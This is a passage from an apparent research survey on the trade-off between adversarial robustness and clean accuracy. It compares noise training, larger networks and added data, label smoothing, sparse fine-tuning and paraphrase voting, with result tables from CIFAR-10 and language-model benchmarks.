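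Tao and colleagues argue that robustness has to come from this stage of training rather than be added later. When they fine-tuned finished models on noisy text, accuracy fell to nearly 0%. That is far below chance on tasks with two or four classes, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. With a learning rate ten times lower, the models kept their clean accuracy, and robustness on film reviews improved by 5 to 8 points.

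The learning rate therefore explains the collapse at least as well as the timing does. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned before its noise training began, so its results are not evidence for starting early. A proper test of timing would use the same noisy data and learning rate at both stages, and would need to include paraphrases, which Tao and colleagues did not test.

Character errors are probably so damaging because most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single wrong character can break a token into several unrelated ones. At the same corruption rate, character errors disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did.

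CANINE, a model that reads one character at a time, avoids this problem. With 10% of characters changed, it kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that read word pieces. All four had the same training, without character noise. Changing how a model reads text can therefore improve robustness without noisy training examples. These percentages are relative to each model's own clean score, so they do not show whether that score was high.

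### More data and larger models

Adding data is the most direct way to test whether lower clean accuracy comes from a conflict in the data or a shortage of examples. The longest series of results is on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to 8/255.

A larger network can reduce the clean cost even without new images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran standard adversarial training on two networks, one with about three times as many parameters as the other. The larger one had 4.6 points higher clean accuracy and 4.2 points higher robust accuracy. With normal training, the smaller network already reaches about 95% accuracy, so the extra size could not have added that much there. Most of the gain in clean accuracy must therefore come from a lower clean cost.

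Other studies added training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million artificial images from a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images, then used the results to choose a more efficient combination.

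The robust accuracies below are all measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, no added images | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| Larger network, no added images | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| Same larger network, unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Still larger network, generated images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |
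| Largest network, generated images (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together at every step. Normal training of such networks gives a clean accuracy of about 96% or a little more, so the clean cost fell from over 8 points in the second row to about 3 in the last. A conflict in the data cannot have caused the part of the cost that disappeared.

The diffusion model in the 2023 study was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the images it generated drew on no new photographs. Much of the information needed for a better classifier must therefore already have been in the original 50,000 photographs, but adversarial training had failed to extract it. This makes it hard to distinguish a shortage of data from a poor training method, because a better method can extract more information from the same data.

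However, Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that scaling will raise robust accuracy only to about 90%. In a small test, they also estimated that people would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some attacks changed an image so much that its original label no longer fit. Wrong labels are therefore a problem for images too at this attack size. The predicted limit applies to robust accuracy, and any remaining clean cost could still come from a conflict in the data.

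The most robust classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is only 1.6 points more robust than the last one in the table, with almost the same clean accuracy, and it too dates from 2024 or earlier. The new methods described below were tested on smaller networks, in most cases without added images, and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are all below 60%. They show the effect of changing the method under those conditions but do not set new records.

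Nobody seems to have run equivalent experiments on paraphrase training for language models. Existing results show no clear benefit from model size. In the comparison of code models, perturbed fine-tuning lowered StarCoder's clean accuracy by about 1 point at both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues' noise training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1 point for the smaller Qwen model and 2 for the larger, though the two models were fine-tuned in different ways.

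Larger language models tend to be more accurate and more consistent before any such training. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on school mathematics problems. From the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), accuracy on the original wording rose from 62.7% to 94.2%, and the share of problems with conflicting results across wordings fell from 47.6% to 16.5%. Like the comparison of refusals across chat models, this does not show how robustness training changes a given model.

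### Weaker attacks on borderline images

*Robust Alignment* tested the effect of weakening the attacks on some training images. It defined borderline images as those that a model classifies correctly but gets wrong after an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the attacks on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable choice of strength raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the model much less robust.

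Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Changing the training could avoid this loss, so a conflict in the data does not explain it. Zhu, Gu and colleagues applied a similar idea to text by undoing the last word change in each attacked sentence.

The new method, RAAT, uses a weaker attack of fixed size on borderline images and adds a consistency loss. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. Let $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ be the altered versions, $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$ the attacked ones, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. The added term is

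$$\ell\Big(f_\theta\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big),\;\lambda f_\theta(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f_\theta(\ddot x)\Big)$$

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one unattacked input and 0.7 for another, it should give 0.8 for an equal blend of the attacked versions of those inputs. The aim is for the output to change gradually with the input, without jumping to another label.

| Training | Smaller network: clean | Smaller network: robust | Larger network: clean | Larger network: robust |
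|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| Earlier consistency method | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| RAAT++ | 79.7% | 47.5% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

RAAT raised the smaller network's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, a small part of the roughly 12-point gap to normal training. An earlier consistency method had already achieved most of that gain. RAAT did not change the larger network's clean accuracy. RAAT++, a variant with a loss based on MART, had lower clean accuracy than standard adversarial training on both networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the inputs and the model's internal representations of them, but these gains are too small to show that the mismatch is a major cause. Their experiment with borderline images is better evidence that the training method contributes to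 the trade-off.

### Softer labels for hard images

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies hard examples, the images that a model most often gets wrong during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead left clean accuracy at 87.3%, so having fewer images is not enough to explain the loss.

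They also trained networks on the hard or easy images alone:

| Training images | Normal training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

This is some of the best evidence from real images for a conflict in the data. Normal training on the hard images worked almost as well as on the easy ones, so the hard images clearly contain patterns that help classify ordinary test images. Adversarial training could hardly use those patterns, and its robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem behave the same way. A shortage of data could still contribute if adversarial training needs more hard images than easy ones to learn anything.

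Adversarial training can still fit the hard images by memorising them. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them got almost none right. Lee and colleagues therefore keep these images but make their labels less strict. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), sets the target probability of the correct class for image $i$ to

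$$t_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The difficulty $s_i$ runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, based on how often the model misclassified the image in the first 90 passes over the data. The parameter $\lambda$ is the correct class's target probability for the hardest image. With $\lambda=0.8$, an image of medium difficulty ($s_i=0.5$) has a target of 0.9, and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. These lower targets reduce the training incentive to memorise images that the model cannot otherwise classify robustly.

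| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same smoothing for every image | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 62.88% | 27.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same smoothing for every image | 63.02% | 27.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | DPLS | 62.95% | 29.33% |

DPLS raised robust accuracy by about 2 points on both datasets and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so it did not directly reduce the loss of clean accuracy. A user could perhaps trade the extra robustness for clean accuracy, for example by lowering the TRADES weight, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. With TRADES, DPLS itself raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

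As with temperature scaling, part of DPLS's apparent gain may come from hindering the attack. On the house-number data, DPLS raised measured robust accuracy by 23.7 points under projected gradient descent, but by only 6.8 points under the stronger attack used for the table.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy stayed about the same. If the same holds for text, wrongly labelled paraphrases of hard examples could lower clean accuracy with little effect on robust accuracy.

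### Updating only a few parameters

Adversarial fine-tuning might also lower clean accuracy by changing parts of a pretrained model that have little to do with robustness. If so, leaving those parts alone should help. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested a method that does this, called SAFT:

1. Train adversarially for one pass over the data, and record the average size of each parameter's gradient.
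2. Select the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients, from the network's main weight matrices.
3. Fine-tune adversarially, updating only those parameters.

The top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for ViT-B, an image transformer:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, all parameters | 85.0% | 41.2% |
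| Adversarial, SAFT | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% |

SAFT matched the robustness of full training but increased the clean cost from 11.2 points to 13.7. On two other transformers, clean accuracy was 5.0 and 4.6 points lower with SAFT than with full training. Updating 7% of ViT-B's parameters instead of 1% raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 82.7%. So unnecessary changes to the rest of the network do not seem to be the main cause of the clean cost. The model apparently needs many adjustable parameters to be both accurate and robust, which is closer to Nakkiran's view that models can be too simple.

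SAFT's effect on clean accuracy also depends on the training objective. Compared with full training, it raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0% with TRADES but lowered it from 75.9% to 70.7% with MART. SAFT more clearly reduces memory use, from 6.6 gigabytes to 5.6, but it saves no time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off.

### Combining answers over paraphrases

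A developer can also leave the model as it is, reword each question when it arrives, and combine the answers. This avoids any damage from training, but it can still turn right answers into wrong ones.

Faghih and colleagues compared majority votes with the answers to the original questions for 13 models on four benchmarks. Voting lowered accuracy in 39 of the 52 comparisons, raised it in 8 and made no difference in 5. On average, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.4% to 90.9% on competition mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.2% to 53.0%.

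The comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting because its baseline is accuracy on the benchmark's original wording. On school mathematics, average accuracy over all wordings was 5.2 points lower than on the original wording, while majority-vote accuracy was 1.3 points lower. A user whose question resembles one of the paraphrases would therefore gain about 4 points from voting. Part of the gap between original and paraphrased wordings comes from paraphrases that changed the problem but passed the meaning checks.

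On the two sets of factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and took the most common grade. A real system would vote on the answers instead. If three of eight answers are "Canberra", the correct answer, and the other five name five different cities, the majority grade is "incorrect", but a vote on the answers would choose Canberra. Real voting might therefore do better on factual questions than these figures suggest.

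They also tried a method that needs less compute on part of SimpleQA. The model writes its own paraphrases and then answers once, with all the wordings in context. The last column below gives the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
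| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as recovered knowledge. The same six also gave more wrong answers, because they declined fewer questions. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited, with 2.4 more correct answers and almost no additional wrong ones. The seventh model, GPT-4o, became more cautious and lost some correct answers.

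With the average of 8.4 paraphrases per school mathematics problem, voting requires more than nine answers to each question instead of one, plus the work of writing and checking the paraphrases. Answering once after self-paraphrasing takes less computation, but the model still has to write all the paraphrases first, and for a short factual question they can be much longer than the answer.

A system could save most of this by paraphrasing only the questions it is likely to get wrong. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failures from a language model's internal state after its first layer, before it generates any output. The 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk contained 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model. Using about nine answers for those inputs and one for the rest would average about 1.8 answers per question. Garg and Beck tested the classifier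 on corrupted text, not paraphrases, and did not combine it with voting. At least two thirds of failures also fell outside the flagged 10%, so paraphrasing only the flagged inputs would leave most failures unaddressed.
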